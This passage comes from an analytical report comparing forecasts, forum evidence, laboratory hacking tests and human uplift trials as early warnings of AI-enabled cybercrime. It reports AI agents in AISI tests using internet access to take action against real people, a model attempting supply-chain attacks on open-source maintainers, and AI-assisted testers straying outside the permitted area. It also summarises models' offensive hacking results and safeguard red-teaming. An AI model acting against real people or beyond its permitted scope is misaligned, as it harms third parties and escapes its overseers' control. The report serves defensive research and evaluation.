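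The change was also recent. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had begun to use AI-enabled malware in live operations. In February 2026 its analysts were still mostly describing faster research, deception and malware development. CyberInsider reported that Google's researchers, in an assessment published on 8 September, had not yet seen attackers find and exploit zero-days fully autonomously. The November case doesn't contradict this, because exploit_agent worked from flaws that already had fixes. Even Google, with access to victims' networks and its own users' requests, had seen little full automation by the time the forum study ended.

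A small number of attackers can also change the exploitation figures without changing forum talk. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about 85 expected at the 2025 rate. Even if a different group exploited each of the 56 extra flaws, that would be only 56 groups, while a large forum has tens of thousands of users. These groups would also have good reason to keep quiet. A report reposted on longform.social cites data from the security company VulnCheck on 39 flaws linked to ransomware attacks in 2025. About a third still had no public or commercial attack code in January 2026, which suggests that the ransomware groups had written their own and kept it private.

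Both the forum research and the attack reports also indicate that AI has mostly changed how criminals carry out familiar crimes. Google's September assessment included an attacker who used AI agents to build and launch a credential theft operation in under six hours and collected thousands of logins. SecurityWeek identifies the attacker as TeamPCP, a criminal group already known for tampering with popular software packages. Google's researchers stressed the operation's speed and independence and said that its techniques were not new. Hughes and colleagues likewise found offenders fitting AI into what they already did. A forum reader looking for new kinds of crime would have missed this change, even though it was causing harm.

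The extortion case of August 2025 is harder to reconcile with the forum evidence. Anthropic described a criminal who attacked 17 organisations using a product anyone could buy. That comes close to the "Stand-Alone Complex", in which one person with AI agents does the work of a gang. Yet Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anything similar in posts up to the end of 2025. One exceptional offender doesn't amount to a structural change, so their conclusion may still hold. But the monitoring missed an early example of the development it was meant to detect.

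The spread of ARTEX should provide a better test of whether forum talk reveals uplift. Attackers in the earlier cases could keep their methods to themselves, but ARTEX is open to everyone and the FBI has publicised its use. If it gives ordinary offenders real uplift, forum members should soon be exchanging guides to it, complaining about it and offering to set it up for a fee. If attacks using it keep growing through 2027 and such posts remain rare, a lack of forum talk about other AI tools will be much weaker evidence that they aren't giving offenders uplift.

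## How accurate threat-intelligence forecasts about AI have been

An analyst who treats forum posts as an early warning is making a forecast, even if nobody writes it down. Security companies and government agencies have published explicit forecasts about AI and crime since at least 2023, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Researchers can therefore check how well these forecasts anticipated AI-enabled attacks, and whether forecasters who read forums did better than the rest.

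### What makes a forecast scorable

Readers can score a forecast that defines an event, sets a date, gives a probability and names the source that will settle whether it happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

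Many warnings about AI lack most of the details needed to score them. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, expected "even more sophisticated and widespread ransomware attacks as AI advances". They gave no date and no measure of sophistication. If half of next year's attacks are more sophisticated and half are cruder, supporters and critics can each cite attacks that fit their view. A scorable version might give a 60% chance that, by the end of 2027, Google will have reported at least three zero-days that attackers found with AI.

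Forecasters need to name in advance the source they will be judged against, because records disagree. In early November 2026, British officials said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the surge in newly found flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But Google's counts had already shown a sharp rise in exploited flaws. A forecaster who chose between these accounts afterwards could claim to have been right either way.

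### What the companies expected

In November 2023 Sophos reported that its researchers had used GPT-4 and a shop template to build a fraudulent online store with AI-made pictures, audio and product descriptions. They could then produce hundreds of similar sites in minutes. One of its data scientists predicted that if AI could create complete, automated threats, "people will eventually use it". That forecast can't be proved wrong because it has no end date. In the same announcement, Sophos said it had found only 100 posts about AI on two forums, compared with 1,000 about cryptocurrency, and that criminals were more sceptical than enthusiastic. That finding described 2023, and Sophos didn't say how long the scepticism would last.

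Sancho and Ciancaglini, the Trend Micro researchers who surveyed the forums in 2023, expected fake audio to take off well before fake video. Convincing audio was easier to make, and they saw no criminal business that could pay for flawless video. The forecast was about order, so it didn't need a date, but nobody defined "taking off", which makes it hard to score. Defenders have since seen criminals use both fake voices and fake video against companies. The same researchers reserved judgement on a claim that "prompt engineer" would become a job. Criminals were advertising for prompt engineers by 2026, but the researchers had made no prediction to score as right or wrong.

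Other parts of the same company made bolder forecasts. Trend Micro's *Proliferation of AI driven Attacks Anticipated in 2024* (2023), a December press release, predicted that generative AI would disrupt the phishing market in 2024. In SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024), published five months later, Trend Micro's forum researchers said that criminal adoption was "still lagging way, way behind industry adoption". They had seen only basic uses of language models, such as producing phishing messages in bulk. They also said they had thought in 2023 that a disruptive breakthrough was possible, but it hadn't come. Sophos' second search of the forums, about a year after its first, also found few new AI products. If "disrupt" means that new services displaced the old ones, the December forecast was probably wrong.

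In May 2024, Trend Micro's forum researchers expected criminals to keep adopting AI attacks gradually for another 12 to 24 months, or until May 2026 at the latest, according to PYMNTS's *Criminals’ Adoption of AI Remains Cautious, Report Finds*. Criminals already had methods that worked, and training their own models was expensive and difficult.

The forecast held up well for the first year. Dupont and colleagues still found mostly experiments on the forums in the first half of 2025. The second year is harder to judge because it included Anthropic's two reports of attacks run largely with Claude, and the rush to AI coding on the forums. But Hughes and colleagues still saw no fundamental change in hacking by mid-2026, so the forecast was probably right. However, "gradual" is as vague as "disrupt", so a strict grader would have to reject both forecasts.

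### What the UK's cyber agency expected

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has made the most careful public forecasts. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources. They express likelihood using a government scale, on which "almost certain" means about 95% or more, "highly likely" about 80% to 90%, and "unlikely" about 25% to 35%.

The main forecast in the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI. The analysts also wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". By that reasoning, an increase caused by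 something else, such as a new ransomware gang, would also count as confirmation.

Two of its narrower forecasts are more useful. The analysts thought more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025. As far as anyone knows, this was right, because the first such attacks described publicly in detail took place in the summer of 2025 or later. The analysts also estimated uplift for three classes of attacker at each stage of an attack. They expected the greatest uplift in phishing and similar deception by the least skilled attackers, who started from a low base. They expected minimal uplift for states and organised criminals in moving from machine to machine inside a network, and none for the least skilled.

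That last estimate was probably too low by the end of the two years, since the attackers in both of Anthropic's 2025 cases had used Claude inside victims' networks. This is uncertain because nobody has measured what either attacker could have done without Claude. The NCSC had assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", but that assumption does not seem to excuse a low estimate. Its example of transformative AI was a system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks, and the coding agents of 2025 were not such systems.

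The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, judged it highly likely that AI would make attacks more numerous and damaging by improving existing techniques rather than by creating new kinds of attack. The prediction about techniques has held so far. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the NCSC described a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. This evidence comes from the agency that made the forecast, but Google's analysts had also seen familiar techniques carried out faster.

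The analysts also expected skilled criminals to bypass the safeguards on AI-enabled tools for commercial security testing and sell access to the tools. They were right that testing tools would become a problem. But Google Threat Intelligence Group and the NCSC later described attackers using frameworks such as ARTEX, which anyone can download, so attackers had less need for a criminal middleman than the forecast implied.

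The most contested forecast was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would need to stay involved. The exploit_agent system that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in November 2026 seems to contradict this, although a defender of the forecast could say its attacks were not advanced because it worked from flaws that already had fixes. "To 2027" could also mean the start or the end of that year.

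The NCSC's Brier score depends on whether a grader counts exploit_agent as an advanced attack. If "unlikely" means 30%, the agency scores 0.09 for its correct forecast about advanced uses before 2025. Its second forecast also scores 0.09 if exploit_agent doesn't count and nothing else does before the deadline. If exploit_agent does count, the second forecast scores 0.49 and the average is 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 the agency would have scored by saying 50% both times.

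In May 2025, the NCSC also made a forecast about something measurable, the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation. It said this time had shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The first known attacks on the BeyondTrust and PHP flaws in 2026 still came up to four or five days after disclosure. Without a starting average, a grader can't tell whether the time has fallen.

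### The grades

In the table, "late" means the event came sooner than the forecaster expected. "Early" would mean it came after the forecast date, but none of the ten forecasts was clearly early. "Probably" marks a grade that depends on a vague word or disputed evidence.

| Date | Forecast | Main basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Sancho and Ciancaglini: fake audio will take off well before fake video | Forums | Unscorable |
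| November 2023 | Sophos: people will eventually use AI for complete, automated scams | Laboratory demonstration | Unscorable |
| December 2023 | Trend Micro: AI will disrupt the phishing market in 2024 | Company judgement | Probably wrong |
| January 2024 | NCSC: AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Experts using many sources | Unscorable |
| January 2024 | NCSC: more advanced uses are unlikely before 2025 | Experts using many sources | Right |
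| January 2024 | NCSC: AI will give little or no help with moving through networks within two years | Experts using many sources | Probably late |
| May 2024 | Trend Micro's forum researchers: adoption will stay gradual for 12 to 24 months | Forums | Probably right |
| April 2025 | Siegel and colleagues: ransomware will become more sophisticated and widespread | Expert judgement | Unscorable |
| May 2025 | NCSC: AI will improve existing techniques rather than create new kinds of attack, to 2027 | Experts using many sources | Right so far |
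| May 2025 | NCSC: fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | Experts using many sources | Probably late |

Both forecasts graded "late" were reassurances, and the only one graded "wrong" was an alarm. Some warnings in 2023 were exaggerated, but cautious experts later underestimated how soon AI agents would be working inside victims' networks.

Europol produced a 2020 report with Trend Micro and UNICRI, the UN crime research institute. Sancho and Ciancaglini describe it as an investigation of how criminals were already exploiting AI, so it could serve as a baseline for later forecasts rather than as a forecast to check for accuracy.

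### Did forum evidence help?

Only one of the six graded forecasts relied mainly on forums, and it was probably right. The best comparison is within Trend Micro, where the people reading forums in May 2024 gave a more accurate picture than the company's press release had five months earlier. They found that criminals were mostly passing requests to ordinary chatbots and cheating one another with fake products.

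The forecasters may have done well only because things changed slowly. Someone who read no forums and always predicted little change would have been right about four of the six graded forecasts, compared with three for the actual forecasters. That person would have missed automated attacks and AI agents working inside networks, as the forecasters did. Forum evidence seems to have helped people resist exaggerated claims, but nothing in these forecasts suggests that it would have helped them recognize when to stop predicting little change.

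The NCSC's forecasts don't help separate the two kinds of evidence, because the agency's open sources may include forum posts and it doesn't say how much weight it gives them.

No systematic study appears to have scored security companies' or agencies' forecasts about AI. Dupont and colleagues mention a 2020 exercise that estimated the probability and severity of future AI-enabled crimes, but those forecasts also need checking. A hand-graded set of ten forecasts is weak evidence. With three right out of six, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 88%. Even that interval is too narrow, because half of the ten forecasts came from one agency and some describe overlapping events. The forecasts were also graded after the outcomes were known, when it is easy to read a vague word generously or harshly.

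A better study would collect every AI forecast that a fixed list of organisations published in a given year. Graders who didn't know the authors would settle the meaning of vague words before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts of 2026 would be a good place to start:

- In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI would fundamentally transform cyber attack and defence within months rather than years.
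- The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.
- According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC also thinks attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" by 2028.

The last two forecasts have dates, but a grader would still have to decide what counts as an AI-powered attack and how many attacks amount to "scale". The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) also covers the period to 2028, so the agency could publish definitions now and grade its forecasts against them later.

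### The claim that 80% of ransomware used AI

The working paper by Siegel and colleagues is better known for a claim about the past. The researchers attributed 2,272 of the 2,811 ransomware attacks in their records from 2023 and 2024, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at MIT's business school, published the paper in April 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at MIT and the other two at Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk.

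The researchers reached that number by listing eight ransomware groups that they considered AI-enabled and counting all of those groups' attacks, which add up to exactly 2,272. They didn't need to find AI in each attack, so a group's whole record would have counted even if it had used a chatbot only once, to translate a ransom note. The result also depended heavily on how they classified a few groups. Removing LockBit, which accounted for 815 attacks, would have cut the share from 81% to 52%.

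Some labels had little support. For Akira's 314 attacks, the researchers cited a web page with the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title. They used this forecast as evidence about attacks in the two years before. They also gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although these 2017 programs spread by following fixed instructions.

From the start, the claim was worded more strongly than the method justified. The paper's subtitle described 80% of ransomware attacks as "AI-driven". Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan wrote in *Newsletter #59* (2025) that 80% of attacks "are now powered by AI". In September, the trade journalist Sivesind repeated the figure in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) and wrote that it "isn't theoretical".

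Security researchers objected that autumn. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said that it labelled almost every major group as an AI user without evidence, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, mocked its method. MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was being updated after "some recent reviews". It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Siegel replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. Even if true, none of those points supports the 80% figure.

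Beaumont's criticism was right about the 80% figure, but his blanket denial of AI ransomware went too far. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". He pointed out that companies which investigate break-ins still trace them to stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is good evidence that attackers were getting in by familiar routes, but it doesn't rule out AI, because an attacker who used a chatbot to write code for an unpatched device would appear in those records as an ordinary case. Anthropic had also reported, three months earlier, the extortion campaign run with Claude.

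A careful estimate would start from individual attacks and include the number of unclear cases. Suppose investigators examined 100 ransomware cases, found clear signs of AI in five, ruled it out in 20 and couldn't tell in the other 75. The share of attacks involving AI could then be anywhere from 5% to 80%.

### Who gains from a warning

Companies that sell protection have a reason to make threats sound large. Dupont and colleagues describe a long-standing sales method in the security industry called FUD ("fear, uncertainty and doubt"), and give the MIT Sloan claim as an example of exaggeration about AI.

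Trend Micro's message about AI and crime has varied. Its December 2023 forecast quoted its vice president of market strategy, who said that businesses must adopt modern security controls. In May 2024 its researchers explained why criminals had little need for AI. Trend Micro's *Alarming Surge in AI-Driven Cybercrime in H1 2024* (2024), a press release issued that August, opened with a warning about a new wave of attacks "leveraging AI and other techniques". It also reported that the company had blocked more than 75.9 billion threats, a total that isn't limited to AI. The headline alone gives nearly the opposite impression to the researchers' explanation.

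In November 2026 Google's analysts published their technical account of exploit_agent and similar systems. The same day, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced that "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and promoted a defence product that uses Gemini. The sales pitch is a reason to rely on the analysts' details rather than the slogan, but not to dismiss the technical findings, since the attacks were real.

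Public agencies may have incentives too, even though they don't sell software. The NCSC's warning about critical infrastructure came with a call for urgent investment in security. An agency is also likely to face more criticism for failing to foresee an attack than for warning of one that never happens. Sceptics can get attention by debunking a famous claim, and AI companies have reason to reassure their customers.

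Vague forecasts suit forecasters because they can attract customers or funding without the risk of being proved wrong later. Buyers of threat intelligence could change this by asking vendors for probabilities with deadlines, and for the accuracy scores of their past forecasts, before renewing a contract.

### When a warning prevents the harm

Forecasters can reply that a good warning may look wrong because people acted on it. Sophos said it had built its fake-shop generator partly to prepare for such scams before they spread. In 2025 the NCSC saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027, but only if defences lagged or stayed the same. That forecast won't have failed if operators improve their defences and the systems stay safe.

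Sometimes a predicted threat doesn't materialise because the warning led someone to act. Google's alert about the planned zero-day attack of May 2026 may be an example. But forecasters could use the same explanation to excuse any false alarm, so they need evidence that a threat existed and that someone's action reduced it.

When defenders prevent attacks, there is usually evidence of it. If attackers are trying a new method and failing, defenders should see blocked attempts, and organisations that followed the advice should suffer less than similar ones that ignored it. Trend Micro's phishing forecast fits this pattern poorly, because the company's own researchers reported that criminals had been slow to adopt AI, not that defenders had stopped a wave of AI attacks. The warnings of 2026 may fit it better. The NCSC reports more attempts using AI agents, and says that they leave less margin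 for error to organisations that neglect basic security. If those organisations suffer most of the damage while well-defended ones see just as many attempts, that would be good evidence that acting on the warnings worked.

Better defences can prevent the harm that forecasters predict, which makes their forecasts hard to judge. Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by predicting attempted attacks as well as harm. For example, a company might give a 70% chance that at least 10% of its clients will face an attack by an AI agent within a year, and a 10% chance that at least 1% will lose data in such an attack. Better defences could make data loss less likely, but the company could still test its forecast of attacks.

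## How laboratory tests and red-teaming compare

Laboratory tests can give the earliest warning of AI uplift because researchers can test a model before its developer releases it, when forum members have only rumours to discuss. But researchers choose the test conditions, and criminals may work under very different ones.

### What each kind of test measures

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and the score is usually the share that a model completes. In hacking benchmarks, many tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a small practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Researchers can give the same tasks to each new model and track how the scores change. But each task is separate, so a high score doesn't show that a model could carry out a long attack.

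Simulated network attacks come closer to that. Researchers build a practice network, called a cyber range, and the model has to move from machine to machine and recover from its own mistakes.

Red-teaming of safeguards measures how hard it is to make a model help with something it should refuse. Experts try to get past the safeguards and record how long this takes and how useful the answers are. Safeguards that they bypass in ten minutes will stop only casual users, while ones that take three weeks will probably make most offenders give up or switch to another model. Safeguards matter most when a model can provide dangerous help, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, evaluates both capabilities and safeguards.

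Human uplift trials measure what people gain from a model, usually as a difference:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled than those who don't. Benchmarks and cyber ranges usually have no comparison group, so they measure capability rather than uplift.

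### Hacking tests of the 2026 models

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months working with the security company SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run without human help. The times and costs below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

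| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive said it had expected the range to last much longer.

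AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model also attacked the same network in all 12 runs, so the results show that it could break into that network reliably, but not how many real companies' networks it could breach.

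The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and devices. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It solved a higher share of the challenges labelled "hard" (39%) than of those labelled "medium" (30%), so Irregular's difficulty labels are only a rough guide.

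On tasks that tested evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and the older model 51%. Nobody was trying to catch the intruder in Zero Energy, so an attacker that has improved much more at breaking in than at hiding may do considerably worse against a company that monitors its network than it did there.

Irregular worked with OpenAI on this evaluation, and OpenAI has an interest in how the results look. But it would be hard to fake success at breaking into real software, and AISI's independent tests also found a large improvement. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra also got a perfect score in OpenAI's own testing on ExploitBench, a public benchmark for writing attacks on known flaws.

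Tests of closed models can also give early warning about open-weight ones. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in hacking ability, and it has since measured smaller gaps. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability in testing, defenders may therefore have a few months before anyone can download a similar model and run it unmonitored. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the leading models' latest jumps in ability.

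British and American government testers also examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, before the company released the weights. They published their findings on 23 July 2026 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models. In 41 tasks involving the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average.

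### A warning before there was anything to attack

Anthropic's cryptography research shows how early a laboratory warning can come. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review.

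The model worked for about 60 hours, which cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on organising the work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

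Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best but still far too slow to use, and it doesn't work on the full cipher.

Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, so criminals had no reason to attack it or discuss it on a forum. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. The designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026). The test therefore prevented a weak scheme from becoming a standard.

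These results are strong evidence of capability but weak evidence about crime, because most offenders don't have $100,000 to spend on research, and those who do can usually find easier ways to steal. They matter more as a sign of what may become cheap. Anthropic says that language models could not break even the most basic ciphers only a year earlier.

### What people gained in trials

AISI commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps less skilled people hack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. In it, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges. Half of them could use leading chatbots of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

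Most differences were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the uplift was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices benefited most on the first questions of a chain, which suggests that AI helped them start and keep going more than it helped with each step.

The trial could have detected a dramatic uplift, but its non-significant result doesn't rule out a smaller one. With about 78 people in each group, a true rise in the success rate from 25% to 35% would reach statistical significance less than a third of the time. A ten-point rise would matter a great deal across thousands of attackers.

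RAND published these results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents had solved all the same challenges, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave the challenges to the coding agent Claude Code, used simple prompts with no meaningful hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

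This follow-up had no human participants, so it didn't measure uplift directly. One agent also used an earlier agent's progress on the same target, which saved it time and money. But if novices almost never finished the harder challenges before, and can now finish them by installing a program and typing a request, the uplift must be large. Anyone who relied on the trial in June 2026 would have been reassured by results from chatbots that were already out of date.

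A trial with a newer tool did find a large effect. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people each spent eight hours on penetration testing, which means looking for weaknesses in a network with its owner's permission. The researchers paired people with similar experience and gave one randomly chosen person in each pair Claude Code, running on a DeepSeek model.

| | With AI | Without AI |
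|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Acted outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The uplift in reaching the internal network was 50 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 24 to 76. An agent working alone with the same model scored 76, above the average for either group, but never got into the internal network. Testing the agent alone would therefore have missed this effect of combining the model with a person. The best score came from someone without AI, so skill still mattered.

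Several differences could explain why Yu and colleagues found so much more uplift than RAND's trial did. Their participants had an agent instead of a chatbot, and the researchers chose a model that seldom refused requests. In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages. The two studies also used different tasks and recruited different people.

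### Who gains most

Aguirre and colleagues found hints that novices gain more than technically trained people, but competition results suggest the opposite. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot, while less skilled teams did worse. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed in other ways. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gives a possible reason for the gap. Many teams ended up handing whole tasks to the AI, and their success with this depended strongly on expertise, because experts wrote more detailed and technical requests.

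Whether novices or experts gain more from AI may depend on how hard the task is. Experts can already do easy tasks, so only novices have room to improve. On harder tasks, experts can correct the AI's mistakes, but novices may not notice them. Better agents could change this by needing less correction. A forum full of beginners could therefore show little uplift from one generation of tools and a lot from the next.

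*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert results. These were computer tasks, so they don't show whether the same people could do the physical work in a laboratory. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to get the best from them.

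### Tests that make a model look too weak

A test can miss an ability because the researchers didn't give the model enough time, the right tools or suitable instructions, a problem called under-elicitation. In Anthropic's AES research, Claude at first wouldn't attempt the problem because it considered an improvement impossible. A researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas and eventually found the attack. If the researcher had accepted Claude's first response, Anthropic would have concluded that the model couldn't find the attack.

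Researchers sometimes accept under-elicitation so that they can compare models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the longest hacking tasks, by the time an expert would need, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a figure. In its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks models would improve further with more. A well-funded attacker has no reason to stay within either limit.

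Test results also go out of date. The newest chatbots in RAND's trial dated from August 2025, and the results came out nine months later. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have nearly quadrupled between those two dates. A model can also change while keeping the same name. A later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a range that no model had solved before.

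Safety measures can also make tests less realistic. AISI used to give agents internet access in some tests because real attackers have it. In August 2026, it reported that agents had used this access to take action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest tests and introduced tighter controls. The controls are clearly justified, but a model that can't use the internet freely may do worse in a test than it would for a criminal.

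### Tests that make crime look too easy

Other features of a test can make an attack look easier than it would be in practice. AISI's earlier ranges began after the attacker had gained access, and their networks had no active defenders. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra exploited a flaw in a browser whose protective sandbox was switched off. Against a normal browser, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

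Researchers have to decide whether to test models with their safeguards on. RAND's participants used chatbots that could refuse their requests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), an eight-week trial of physical laboratory work with 153 novices, used models without their safety classifiers and gave participants four hours of training in using AI. The two results aren't interchangeable, because RAND's approach is closer to what an ordinary customer would experience, while the biology trial comes closer to showing what someone could do with a good jailbreak or an unrestricted open-weight model.

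Most tests also leave out the bottlenecks after a break-in, such as negotiating with the victim and moving the money. A model that raises the success rate of break-ins from 10% to 50% may add little to a gang's income if the gang can handle only two victims a month and already has more than that.

### The Cambridge objection and the reply

Hughes and colleagues consider laboratory tests a poor guide to what criminals adopt, partly because of the skill and cost involved and partly because a new AI method may work well without making crime more profitable. They compare jailbreaking experiments with Rowhammer, a complex attack on computer memory that researchers have demonstrated but criminals have largely ignored. Sophos' findings support this view. The company built a fake-shop generator in 2023, but its search of the forums a year later still found few new AI products.

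The strongest argument for laboratory tests is that they can be run before a model is released. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, shortly before OpenAI released it, when no forum member could have described using it. OpenAI could have delayed the release or strengthened the guardrails in response. AISI published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, so most defenders got them after release but before widespread misuse.

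The objection's points about skill and cost have also become weaker. Sperisen and colleagues used prompts that anyone could write and spent less than $20. The median attack on Zero Energy cost $168, which a criminal could easily afford, although they might not be able to get unrestricted access to such a model.

Laboratory tests can show that an attack is cheap and easy, but not that anyone will prefer it to what they already do. A successful test is therefore better evidence that defenders should prepare than that attacks will increase by a certain amount.

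### The four sources side by side

| | Laboratory tests | Forum talk | Platform misuse data | Incident records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest possible warning | Before release | Usually when members start trying a released model | When someone first makes a suspicious request | After an attack has begun |
| Population covered | Models, or volunteers | People who post where researchers can read | Users of one company's service | Victims who notice and report an attack |
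| Counterfactual | Measured only in trials with a comparison group | Members' own guesses | Not measured | Rarely known |
| Blind spots | Motive, criminal logistics and usually active defenders | Secretive groups and private chats | Open-weight models and other companies' services | Unreported attacks and hidden uses of AI |
| Producer's incentives | Developers want models to look capable but safe, and testing bodies want to show that testing matters | Security companies sell protection, and academics benefit from striking or contrarian findings | Companies choose which cases to publish | Victims may hide attacks, and investigators may emphasise AI to attract attention |

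Human uplift trials test volunteers rather than criminals, who may be more persistent because they expect to make money. Criminals can also spend months on a task that a volunteer must finish in eight hours. But fear of arrest may deter them from using a chatbot that records their requests.

Combining the sources can show where a threat has stalled. Suppose a trial shows large uplift, forum members praise the same tool, and an AI company sees many attempts, but incidents don't rise. Either defences are working, the harm is going unrecorded, or a later step in the crime is holding attackers back. If the trial shows no uplift while incidents rise, researchers should check whether their participants had the same tools as the attackers.

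### Threat evidence in safety frameworks

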